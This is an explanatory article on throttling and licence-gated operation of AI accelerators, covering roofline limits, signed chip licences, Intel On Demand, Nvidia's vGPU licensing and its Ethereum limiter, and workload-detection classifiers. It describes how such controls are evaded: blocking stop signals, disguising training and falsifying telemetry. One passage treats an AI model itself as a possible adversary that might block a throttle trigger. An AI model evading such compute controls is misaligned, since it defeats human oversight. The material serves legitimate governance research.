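# On-chip performance throttling and licence-gated operation of AI accelerators

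## What sets an accelerator's speed and how a chip checks permission

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU), built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Throttling means deliberately reducing the chip's performance without switching it off. Licence-gated operation means that the chip runs, or runs at full speed, only while it has a valid licence, which is a digitally signed message allowing that particular chip to run for a set time or amount of work. Chip makers first used such techniques to sell or withhold features of hardware that customers already had. Since 2024, researchers have proposed them for AI accelerators, with aims that include enforcing export controls, making stolen chips useless and keeping a means of halting dangerous AI development. Most of the newer designs exist only as written proposals, simulations or prototypes. In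 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms by readiness and classed off-switches built into the hardware as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

### From memory to arithmetic

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and running it means multiplying those weights by incoming data. An accelerator keeps the weights in off-chip memory (DRAM), stacked next to the processor inside the same package. The weights pass through the L2 cache, a smaller and faster memory that all the processor's cores use, and then across the interconnect, the wiring that joins the cache to the cores. Each core also has its own small working memory, which engineers confusingly call "shared memory" because the threads running inside the core share it. The weights finally reach the arithmetic units. In an Nvidia chip, the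 most important of these are the Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers, such as four-by-four blocks.

NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* lists 108 cores, 40 MB of L2 cache and 80 GB of off-chip memory for the A100, an older data-centre chip. The cache therefore holds about a two-thousandth as much as the memory. The company's Rubin GPU has the same general layout on a larger scale. NVIDIA lists 224 cores with 896 Tensor Cores, and 288 GB of memory that can deliver up to 22 terabytes a second. Training runs that spread over many chips also depend on separate links between GPUs, which carry up to 3.6 terabytes a second, about a sixth of the memory's rate.

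A designer can put a limit at any point along this path. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated cuts to the off-chip memory, L2 cache, interconnect and shared memory of an A100. GPUs normally contain circuits that can slow the chip by lowering its voltage and clock frequency as it runs, and raise them again. It is less obvious how much a given cut slows a given program.

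### The memory-or-arithmetic limit

To finish a calculation a chip has to move the data and do the sums. The sums take the number of operations divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate, in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The movement takes the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth, in bytes per second. An accelerator does both at once, fetching the next block while it works on the present one, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. Dividing the operations by that time gives the speed:

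speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

Engineers call this the roofline model because its graph slopes upward as operations per byte increase and then goes flat. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), teaching material from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the rule in the same form.

Some real numbers help. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook that Google DeepMind engineers wrote in 2025, gives the Nvidia H100 a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing one by the other puts the crossover near 295 operations per byte. A program that does 100 operations on each byte it fetches can therefore reach only 335 trillion per second, a third of the peak, while one that does 600 reaches the peak.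 Suppose that a designer now halves either the memory bandwidth or the arithmetic rate:

| H100, trillion FLOP per second | Program with 100 operations per byte | Program with 600 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 335 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth halved | 168 | 989 |
| Arithmetic rate halved | 335 | 495 |

Each cut halves the speed of one program without slowing the other. A throttle therefore slows some programs more than others, whether or not its designer intends it to.

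A program's operations per byte depend mostly on how often the chip reuses each weight it fetches. A model layer with D inputs and F outputs, processing a batch of B items at 16-bit precision, does 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes. That is BDF/(BD + DF + BF) operations per byte, or roughly B when the batch is small. In NVIDIA's example, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs does 315 operations per byte with a batch of 512 items, and 1 with a single item. On an H100, the large batch would just reach the peak rate, and the single item would run at about a third of one per cent of it. The two phases of running a language model, reading the prompt and producing the answer, tend to fall on opposite sides of the operations per byte needed to reach the peak rate.

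The number of operations a program must perform per byte of memory traffic to keep an accelerator's arithmetic units busy has risen, because arithmetic rates grew faster than bandwidth. By published figures, this threshold at 16-bit precision was about 139 operations per byte on Nvidia's V100, 153 on the A100 and 295 on the H100. A program that kept the V100's arithmetic units busy may therefore spend its time on an H100 waiting for memory.

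These limits are upper bounds. H100s usually reach only 80 to 85 per cent of the claimed peak, and a small job can fall well below both limits because it gives the chip too little parallel work to cover the delay, or latency, of each memory access. Lengthening that delay is therefore another way to slow some programs. The advertised peak also depends on how it is measured. Nvidia advertises up to 50 petaflops (50,000 trillion operations a second) for Rubin, but that is for 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* describes it as a "sparse" figure, which assumes that a fixed share of the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. A rule that limits a chip to a percentage of its peak therefore has to specify the number format and whether the peak is sparse.

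### How a chip checks a licence

A licence check has to work on a chip whose holder may want it to fail. The check relies on public-key signatures. The authoriser, the body or group of bodies that grants permission, signs licences with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since, but cannot use that key to produce signatures. A small circuit is enough to do this check. A chip that only checks licences in this way contains no secret for an intruder to extract, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. An intruder could still replace the public key with another, so designers fix it in the chip's wiring or put it inside signed firmware.

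A licence with a genuine signature could unlock thousands of chips unless it is tied to one of them. Each chip therefore needs a device identity, a number that nobody can change, and the licence must contain the same number. The licence must also be fresh, or the holder could keep reusing it. One solution is to number the licences and have the chip accept only a number higher than the last. Another is to use a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a random number, sends it with its request, and accepts only a licence that contains that number and is signed by the authoriser. Petrie estimates that a random 128-bit number has about a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching one from an earlier licence, even after 36 trillion licences.

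If the licence passes, the chip adds to its usage allowance, which is how much more work it may do, or how long it may run, before it needs a new licence. A meter counts the allowance down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists quantities the meter could count, including clock cycles, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory, energy and elapsed time. The chip does not need a permanent connection, because the request and the licence are small files that can be sent by e-mail or carried on a storage device. This is why the method is called offline licensing.

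In some designs, the licence check is performed by the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the chip, so the check is only as secure as the firmware. Two common features protect the firmware. Secure boot checks at start-up that it carries the manufacturer's signature. Older versions also carry a genuine signature, including those that have known faults or predate the licence check. Rollback protection therefore uses a counter that only goes up to stop the chip from loading anything older than the recorded version. After a fault is repaired, the chip can still load the faulty version until somebody advances the counter. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), lists both features. The manufacturer's signing key needs as much protection as the authoriser's, since anyone who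 has it can issue firmware without the licence check.

A counter that cannot go down needs memory that can be written only once, such as fuses or antifuses. A fuse is a tiny link that a current permanently breaks, and an antifuse is a gap that a high voltage permanently closes. Each stores one bit, and the chip counts up by writing the bits in sequence. Recording one licence a day for five years takes more than 1,800 bits, and Petrie guessed that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. Licences that last longer use fewer bits, and random nonces remove the need for a counter.

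Attestation works in the other direction, with the chip signing a report about its own identity, firmware and settings. It signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer has the matching public key on record. Before granting another licence, an authoriser can use the report to confirm that the chip has current firmware and that its rollback counter has moved. Here the chip does contain a secret, and anyone who extracted it could forge reports. Designers therefore pair attestation with tamper response, which disables the chip or wipes its keys when sensors detect interference, or at least with tamper evidence, which leaves traces for an inspector to find.

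Chips already on sale include much of this machinery. Ansari describes the H100 as having keys fused in at manufacture, secure boot and attestation. But manufacturers have mostly designed chip security to protect users' data from outsiders, and O'Gara and colleagues stress that under a licence scheme the possible attacker is the user, who has physical possession of the chip. The existing features show that engineers could build a licence scheme on today's chips, but they are much weaker evidence that it would hold against a determined owner.

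### Fixed or changeable, lapse or trigger, stop or slow

Some limits are fixed at manufacture. United States export rules, for example, cap the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions. A fixed limit needs no keys, renewals or authoriser, but nobody can lift it for a trusted customer or tighten it after the sale. Ma and Forzani also object that it leaves the chip unable to run frontier AI at all. Other limits can be changed in use. They let the chip run at full speed until some condition arises, so somebody must have the power to set or change that condition.

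That condition may be a lapse, where permission runs out and no new licence replaces it. Or it may be a trigger, meaning an authenticated signal or an event on the chip that turns the limit on.

The chip can respond by stopping, as in Petrie's off-switch, or by slowing down. Ansari reports a licence scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU falls back to 1 per cent of its performance, so that a day's work would take more than three months. Ma and Forzani favour graded slowing, arguing that a full stop also halts harmless work on the same machine and suits only a threat that is certain and severe. The responses can be combined in any way, so a chip could slow down when its licence lapses and stop when a trigger occurs.

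### Why designers prefer lapse to a stop signal

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. If a chip runs until it receives a stop signal, the owner can keep it running by blocking the signal. Signing the signal prevents false commands but does not ensure that a genuine one arrives. If the chip instead needs a renewed licence to keep running, blocking messages causes it to stop when the current licence expires, and the owner would need the authoriser's private key to forge a new one. Engineers call this arrangement a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed.

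This reasoning assumes a holder who resists. An operator slowing machines in its own data centre, perhaps because an AI system on them is misbehaving, controls the network and can send a signal that takes effect at once. Ma and Forzani's scheme is partly meant for this case, and they treat the AI model itself as a possible adversary. They accept that an adversary may try to intercept or block an outside trigger, and their scheme works only if the trigger's route is as well protected as the throttle. Detecting misbehaviour on the chip would remove the need for an outside trigger, but it relies on advances in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

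Letting a licence lapse is also a slow way to stop a chip, because the authoriser can only decline to renew it and the chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance. With 30-day licences, this takes up to 30 days, or about 15 on average across a fleet whose licences expire on staggered dates. Holders could extend the delay by saving up licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. Shorter licences reduce the delay but place a greater burden on honest users.

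Users depend on licence renewal for as long as they own the chips. A fleet of 100,000 chips on weekly licences needs about 14,000 renewals a day, and a failure anywhere in the renewal process stops chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. A network failure could stop them temporarily, and the destruction of all the authoriser's keys would stop them permanently. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough to restore communications, for example several days, along with backup keys in different places and emergency routes such as satellite links. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences. Requiring several independent parties to sign makes theft harder, but any party that is absent or refuses can then hold up a renewal, unless signatures from only some of them are enough.

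An authoriser may also withhold renewal for reasons that the owner thinks illegitimate. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline ruleset of computations that the chip would always permit, even without a licence, such as work on small clusters or specific programs approved in advance. They concede that errors in the baseline would be hard to correct, because an owner who was content with it could decline the update and keep using the chip.

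## Intel's paid processor features, 2010 to 2025

Intel has twice sold processors with working parts switched off and then charged customers to turn them on. The Upgrade Service, which began in 2010, did this for low-end PCs, and Software Defined Silicon, later marketed by Intel as Intel On Demand, did it for server chips. The Upgrade Service used software on the PC to check the buyer's code with an Intel server. With Software Defined Silicon, the processor itself checked a signed licence, so it much more closely resembles the schemes proposed for AI chips.

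### A $50 code for one Pentium

The Upgrade Service started with a card sold in a few shops for one processor, the Pentium G6951. The buyer paid $50, ran a small installer, typed in the key from the card and restarted the computer (Burt, 2010, *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*). This gave the processor an extra megabyte of cache and enabled hyper-threading, which lets each core work on two streams of instructions at once. The model number also changed to G6952 (Vättö, 2011, *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models*).

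According to WikiChip's *Upgrade Service*, the upgrade was tied to the motherboard rather than the chip, and the motherboard probably stored it alongside the PC's start-up firmware. Anyone who replaced the motherboard lost the upgrade.

Intel's spokesman George Alfs told the BBC that the service saved people from buying a new system or taking the old one in for a physical upgrade. The writer Cory Doctorow called the idea "fundamentally anti-private-property" because it made buyers mere licensees of a machine they had paid for. According to WikiChip, the review site PC Perspective objected on more practical grounds that the customer could have bought a Core i3 in the first place for about $15 more. WikiChip, more sympathetic than most, points out that no other Pentium of that generation had hyper-threading enabled, and that the upgrade could suit someone who had bought a cheap computer second-hand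 or received it as a gift.

In 2011 Intel extended the service to more models and began selling increases in clock speed. The upgrade took a Pentium G622 from 2.6 to 3.2 GHz, a gain of 23 per cent, and a Core i3-2102 from 3.1 to 3.6 GHz. Intel had in effect sold these chips throttled. Resellers now set the price. An Intel spokesperson quoted in CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program* described the reception of the 2010 pilot as "generally positive" and the cost of running it as negligible. One system builder interviewed by CRN saw a new source of revenue, while another could not imagine presenting the scheme to a customer as a benefit. Accounts differ on whether Intel ended the service in 2011 or 2013.

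### The locked features of the Xeon chips

Intel introduced On Demand with the fourth generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors, launched in January 2023. It had already tried the idea with some customers on the two previous generations. HPCwire, a trade publication, counted 36 models with On Demand among the 52 that Intel announced, at prices from $624 to $10,710.

Most of the locked parts were what Intel calls accelerators. These are not AI accelerators but small circuits inside a general-purpose processor, each of which takes over one kind of job from the cores. A chip could contain several of the same type. Supermicro's *Intel® Built-In Accelerators* explains that each processor came with between zero and four of them already on, and that on eligible models a customer could pay to raise the number. Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024), a guide for the company's server customers,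 describes most of the features on offer:

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts, decrypts and compresses data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Shares queued work among the cores |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves data between memory, storage and network |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries |
| Software Guard Extensions | Keeps a program's code and data in encrypted regions of memory |
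| Virtual RAID on CPU (fifth generation only) | Combines several drives into one array |

Customers could pay in two ways, which Intel called activation and consumption. Activation was a one-time licence that the server maker could install at the factory or the customer could add later. Consumption was pay-per-use, through providers such as HPE, Lenovo and phoenixNAP. Intel told the review site ServeTheHome that consumption customers could turn features on and off as needed, according to *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward*. Intel did not answer HPCwire's questions about how it would charge.

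### From authorisation code to working feature

A Lenovo customer who bought an upgrade after delivery received an authorisation code by e-mail. The customer then read the processor's Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a 64-bit number that identifies the individual chip, and entered it on Lenovo's website along with the code and the server's type and serial number. The website produced an activation key, a file that the customer downloaded and installed through the server's management software. The processor did not need its own connection to Intel or Lenovo.

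The file could also reach the processor through the operating system. Box (2022), an Intel engineer, submitted a Linux driver for this, titled *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, and the Linux kernel documentation (2022) describes the steps. Software first loads an Authentication Key Certificate and then a Capability Activation Payload, which is the licence for a particular feature. The processor stores both in its non-volatile memory (NVRAM), which keeps its contents when the power is off. Dedicated hardware uses the certificate to check the licence and, if the licence is genuine, changes the processor's configuration. The feature becomes fully active only after a cold reboot, in which the server loses power and starts again.

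Intel (2022) published the format of the licence. It contains a type (one-time or metered), a 64-bit tracking identifier, the PPIN of the processor it belongs to, and a list of codes for the features to enable. The chip stores a 384-bit hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the key used for the licence's signature. Because each licence is tied to one processor, a customer who replaced a failed processor had to enter the old and new PPINs on Lenovo's website, which then issued a new licence key.

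The licence format has no field for an expiry date or a nonce. A permanent upgrade needs neither, because its buyer gains nothing by installing the same licence twice. The holder of an operating licence that expires would benefit from reinstalling it.

Two other details suited occasional upgrades better than regular renewals. The NVRAM can take only a limited number of updates, and the chip sets warning flags when it has used 50, 75 and 90 per cent of them. The chip also caps how many licences and certificates a customer can load before the next power cycle, and it counts failed attempts against a separate threshold. A weekly operating licence that worked the same way would use up the NVRAM's updates far faster than a single upgrade, and each renewal would require a server restart.

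### How the chip reported and metered use

After activation, software could read back a state certificate listing the licences on the processor. Customers could upload this certificate so that Lenovo's records matched the chip, which Lenovo invited but did not require.

Metering used a second record, the meter certificate. Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported that Linux 6.2 added support for reading it, in preparation for the consumption model. The certificate contains the PPIN, a reference counter that runs while the processor has power, and a separate counter for each metered feature. By default, the counters count in seconds. If the reference counter rose by 2,592,000 over a billing period and a feature's counter rose by 259,200, the processor had been on for 30 days and the customer owed for three days of that feature. Each 32-bit counter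 can hold about 136 years of seconds.

Intel's meter adds up use for billing, rather than counting down an allowance as the meter in an AI licence scheme does. Intel's published licence format has no field for a maximum amount of use, so enforcement would have depended on the contract between the customer and the provider.

A customer who pays by use has a reason to under-report that use. Intel addressed this with attestation, based on an industry standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model). Another component sends the On Demand hardware a challenge to confirm that it is genuine, and can then request signed hashes of the memory regions that hold the state and meter certificates. A certificate altered after it left the chip would no longer match its hash. In Intel's description, the component that sends the challenge is the server's own root of trust, which the rest of the machine's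 security relies on. A regulator checking chips remotely would also need a link to that component that it could trust.

### How buyers and analysts received On Demand

Intel presented On Demand as a way for customers to avoid paying for unused hardware. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at the company, told HPCwire that customers often do not know on the first day whether their software will use an accelerator, because adapting the software takes time. Intel also said that customers wanted to move spending from capital budgets to operating budgets. ServeTheHome's reviewer thought Intel would benefit too, because it could avoid making a separate model for every combination of accelerators.

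The same reviewer complained mainly about the price. Intel was not discounting its processors, as a company might if it expected to earn money from later upgrades. The reviewer concluded that Intel aimed to get more money from existing customers rather than win new ones. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis doubted that making users pay for silicon was a winning strategy, and noted that the locked circuits took up space that Intel could have used for more cores. Intel's main rival, AMD, did not charge customers to unlock features. Jim McGregor of Tirias Research thought that paying by use made sense for cloud companies, which already bill by the minute, but would be awkward for businesses that owned their servers.

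Linux developers had argued over the principle a year earlier, in the reader comments under *Thoughts on software-defined silicon* (2022) on the news site LWN. Defenders pointed out that chip makers already disable working parts at the factory to sell one design at several prices, and that a software lock at least lets the owner change the decision later. Critics worried less about a one-time fee than about recurring fees, because a processor might lose its better features whenever the owner stopped paying. One reader called the possibility of remote parties deciding that a machine should stop operating "a tremendous threat vector". Another, who had worked for a company that sold hardware with certificate-locked features, said the equipment makers who bought it always bargained until the price included every feature, so end users never really installed certificates.

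### A quiet end

Intel archived the On Demand repository on GitHub on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, making it read-only, though others may still copy the code. Phoronix noticed the change and found that Intel had also removed most of the On Demand pages from its website, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. A support page on the fifth-generation accelerators remained, last reviewed on 9 February 2026. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not have On Demand, according to Killian in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

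TechRadar reported that Intel made no formal announcement and gave little public explanation, so the reasons in circulation come from the press. Killian thought On Demand's unpopularity was the likely cause. TechRadar wrote that cloud buyers had refused to pay for capabilities already in their processors, and TechPowerUp wrote that the scheme had never been widely adopted. These explanations fit the early criticism, but no sales figures accompany them. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear whether On Demand had ever become popular, and took the archiving as a sign that it had not. Cost-cutting may also have played a part, since Intel was archiving many other open-source projects during a corporate restructuring, according to a separate Tom's Hardware report.

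### An easier case than an AI operating licence

With On Demand, Intel put signed, chip-specific licences into a commercial line of processors, together with metering and attestation. This is strong evidence that such a system can be manufactured, but it was a weak test of security because owners had little reason to attack it. The licences added optional features to a processor that worked without them, so defeating the check would have gained an owner only a few extra circuits. An operating licence for an AI chip would give the owner a stronger motive to defeat the check, because the licence adds no features and the owner loses the use of an expensive chip without it.

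Customers who disliked On Demand could also buy from AMD or choose an Intel model with the accelerators already enabled. If the law required a licence on every advanced AI chip, customers could not avoid it by switching to another model or to another supplier the law covered.

A one-time On Demand licence is stored in the Xeon processor's own memory and does not expire, so features that customers had already paid for should keep working after Intel closes the service. If those Xeons had needed a renewed licence to run at all, Intel would have had to remove that requirement before ending the programme, or its customers' servers would have stopped.

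## Nvidia's virtual GPU licences and cryptocurrency mining limiter

Nvidia has sold two products that slow down under defined conditions, which makes them closer to what researchers propose for AI chips than Intel's paid upgrades were. Its virtual GPU software, which is still on sale and can be used on AI accelerators such as the H100, slows down without a licence. The Lite Hash Rate limiter of 2021 slowed gaming cards when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The virtual GPU software only has to check for a licence, whereas the limiter had to identify what the card was being used for.

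### Twenty minutes without a licence

Virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical server) share a GPU. By default, each virtual machine borrows a licence when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. The licence usually comes over the network from a licence server. NVIDIA's *Licensing* includes a sample status report for virtual GPUs on an H100, in which the licence expires the next morning, so a machine that runs longer has to renew it.

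A machine that cannot get a licence still starts at full speed, but what happens next depends on the product. Nvidia sells one version for AI and other computing, and several for graphics and remote desktops. The graphics figures below come from release 16 of NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. The current guide describes the same two stages but no longer gives figures.

| Time since start without a licence | Computing version | Graphics versions |
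|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | Compute performance cut to "an idle level" | At most 15 frames a second; CUDA programs run more slowly |
| After 24 hours | No further stage | At most 3 frames a second; CUDA stops working; the machine gets limited GPU resources |

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running general computation, including AI, on its GPUs, so an unlicensed graphics machine loses the usual means of doing AI work after a day. Some programs crash instead of slowing down. NVIDIA's *Luxmark causes a segmentation fault on an unlicensed Linux client* (2026) describes a test program that fails because it cannot use CUDA, and Nvidia lists the status as "Not an NVIDIA bug".

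Nvidia is more lenient with a machine that had a licence and then lost contact with the server. The computing version runs at full speed for another seven days by default, though customers who use Nvidia's Delegated License Service can change that period. The seven days allow time to repair a network fault, as do the multi-day licences that Petrie recommends for AI chips. Full speed returns as soon as the machine gets a valid licence, whereas Intel's server chips needed a cold reboot.

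### Limits set by software or by contract

Nvidia enforces these limits through software, and its guides describe no licence check in the silicon. It has also changed the penalty between releases. NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing User Guide* describes an early release that limited unlicensed virtual GPUs on Tesla M6 and M60 cards to 3 frames a second and a low screen resolution from the start. A later release let unlicensed virtual GPUs on the same two cards run at full capability and only warned Windows users, according to NVIDIA's *GRID Licensing Guide*.

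The software enforces licences for virtual GPUs and for whole GPUs used for professional 3D graphics. For whole GPUs used for ordinary PC applications, there is no technical limit, and NVIDIA relies on the end-user agreement alone. The status command then reports the product as licensed even though the machine has never borrowed a licence, so its output is no substitute for attestation. For one type of shared desktop, the contract requires a licence for every simultaneous user, but the software checks for only one.

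This arrangement presumably works because most customers are businesses that Nvidia can identify, bill and sue. A regulator could not count on being able to identify or penalise the owner of a smuggled chip. Virtual GPU licensing shows that a supplier can slow AI computing on accelerators in commercial use when permission lapses, and restore full speed without a restart. It provides little evidence about whether such a limit would withstand an owner who controls the server and wants to remove it.

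### Half speed for Ethereum

In 2021, Ethereum depended on miners, whose computers applied a mathematical function called a hash to one input after another until an output met the network's condition. The network rewarded the successful miner with coins. The number of attempts per second is the hash rate. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that early that year a miner could earn about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card. Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and gamers could hardly find any.

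On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced that the software driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half, and that miners could buy a separate line of mining cards instead (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). In the same post, Nvidia said its aim was to get gaming cards to gamers.

Smith and Cutress also saw a commercial motive. When an earlier mining boom ended, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia's sales. The new mining cards had no display outputs, so miners could not resell them to gamers. The cards were not obviously good value for miners. The fastest made 86 million attempts a second on 320 watts, while an unrestricted RTX 3080 made 98 million on 224.

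In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Nvidia exempted the RTX 3090 because the $1,500 card took longer to earn back its price and attracted fewer miners. The RTX 3050 and a 12 GB version of the RTX 3080 later received a third version of the limiter.

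Cards already sold kept their full speed. Smith and Cutress pointed out that Nvidia could do little about these cards because owners could keep using their existing drivers.

Nvidia told PC Gamer that users could not remove the limiter, and described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*). The driver thus detected mining, while the chip and the BIOS, which is the card's firmware, helped ensure that the driver included the limiter. Nvidia published few technical details.

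The firmware on cards Nvidia made from May 2021 also required a minimum driver version, so the cards would not work with drivers that predated the limiter. This resembles rollback protection, applied to the driver instead of the firmware. The silicon may also have changed, as the card maker Galax listed new chip model numbers for the cards with the limiter, though Nvidia had not confirmed them when Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021) appeared.

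### How long the limiter held

Nvidia mistakenly weakened the limiter within weeks through one of its own releases, and third parties later defeated it. Nvidia put the RTX 3060 on sale on 25 February 2021, admitted the mistake in mid-March and later corrected it with a new driver (Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*). The revised cards began shipping in mid-May.

By August 2021, miners could get about 70 per cent of the full hash rate from limited cards, according to *NiceHash officially cracks NVIDIA LHR limiter on Windows Linux platforms*. On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that it had restored full speed on some cards (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022)). Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reported that only the third version of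 the limiter still worked at that point. The revised limiter had therefore worked as intended for about three months, and partly for almost a year.

The limiter may have lasted long enough to be of some use to Nvidia. By May 2022 Ethereum was about to stop using miners, as Cibean noted in *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*, and it did so that September. It is much less clear whether the limiter helped more gamers get cards. Smith and Cutress had expected little effect while mining stayed so profitable. Card prices did fall from about the beginning of 2022, but too much else was changing to attribute the fall to the limiter.

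### Recognising a workload

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise. It spent its time waiting for memory and read from almost entirely random addresses, which Smith thought made it easy to tell apart from games and even other computing. He had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. Miners could not simply change the pattern, because everyone on the network had to run the same algorithm. A reader commenting under Smith and Cutress's article pointed out that any change would split the currency in two.

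Nvidia's detector covered only Ethereum's family of algorithms and did not limit mining of other cryptocurrencies, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*.

Billy Tallis, a colleague of Smith and Cutress, argued in the same comments that deciding when the limiter should activate was harder for Nvidia than making it secure. A chip can easily measure its own clock speed, Tallis wrote, but working out what a program is trying to do is a different kind of problem, closer to what antivirus software does. A usage meter avoids this problem because it counts the same way for every program, which is why Petrie expected counting clock cycles to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limits.

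A recogniser misses some forbidden work and flags some permitted work, and the second kind of error can be common. In *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking*, Tanana (2024) tried to detect programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, based on how heavily each program used the GPU and its memory. The method caught 80 per cent of the mining samples but also flagged 20 per cent of the legitimate GPU-heavy programs.

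Efforts to recognise AI training have been more successful. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It caught 98.9 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3.1 per cent of the rest.

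Those error rates are more worrying if a flag automatically slows the chip. Suppose that 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are running forbidden training and the other 99,000 are running permitted work. The classifier would catch 989 of the 1,000 but also flag about 3,000 of the others, so about three in four slowed chips would be running permitted work. Repeating the check before slowing a chip would correct only random errors, and a program mistaken for training once will probably be mistaken for it again.

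Adjusting the classifier's threshold trades false alarms against missed detections. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer fewer.

An operator may also disguise the work, and the hardest disguises reduced the accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method to between 43 and 87 per cent. The readings also reach the monitor through software, so an operator who owns the hardware could falsify them unless the chip protects them.

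Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that weakness by clamping their own probe around the power cable of a single H200. They separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. For the hardest of four disguises, a detector developed without examples of that disguise identified training only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. A rule written for that disguise raised the rate to at least 98 per cent, but writing it required knowing about the disguise in advance.

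However, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, which is in the same range as the mining limiter's own penalty. A good recogniser can therefore slow forbidden training even when it fails to detect it.

None of these systems can distinguish permitted training from forbidden training. Nvidia wanted to slow all Ethereum mining on the limited cards, so recognising the algorithm was enough. A rule on AI would probably allow most training and forbid the rest, depending on who is doing it, how large the model is or whether the developer has approval. A chip's power draw reveals little about any of these. AI developers can also change their algorithms without anyone's consent. Designs that slow AI more than other work, such as Ma and Forzani's, are meant to avoid classifying each program, but they also slow both permitted and forbidden AI.

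### Consumer cards and data-centre chips

Many anonymous owners each had a modest reason to defeat the mining limiter. At the earnings Smith and Cutress reported, an unrestricted RTX 3080 would have made about $12 a day, so the limiter cost its owner about $6 a day. That would hardly pay for laboratory work on a single card. But a software method that works on one card can be copied to all of them at almost no cost, and a mining company with many users had good reason to look for one. Nvidia had no practical way to inspect cards in people's homes.

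Large companies own most data-centre chips, as Petrie notes, and keep them in buildings that an inspector can visit. These companies have more to lose from getting caught, and a regulator could refuse further licences to one whose chips had gone missing. An attack also has to work reliably on thousands of chips to be much use for training a large model. Petrie therefore prioritises blocking cheap attacks that spread easily, and regards physical attacks that need delicate work on each chip as a smaller danger.

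But the remaining attackers may be far more capable than miners. A large company or a government could buy specialist equipment and spend years on the attack, and it would have the chips in hand. A failure could also have more serious consequences. When the mining limiter failed, Nvidia had still sold the card, and the harm was a tighter supply of cards for gamers. If a limit on AI chips failed after a few months, the chips' owner might by then have trained the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

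## Firmware licences for AI chips

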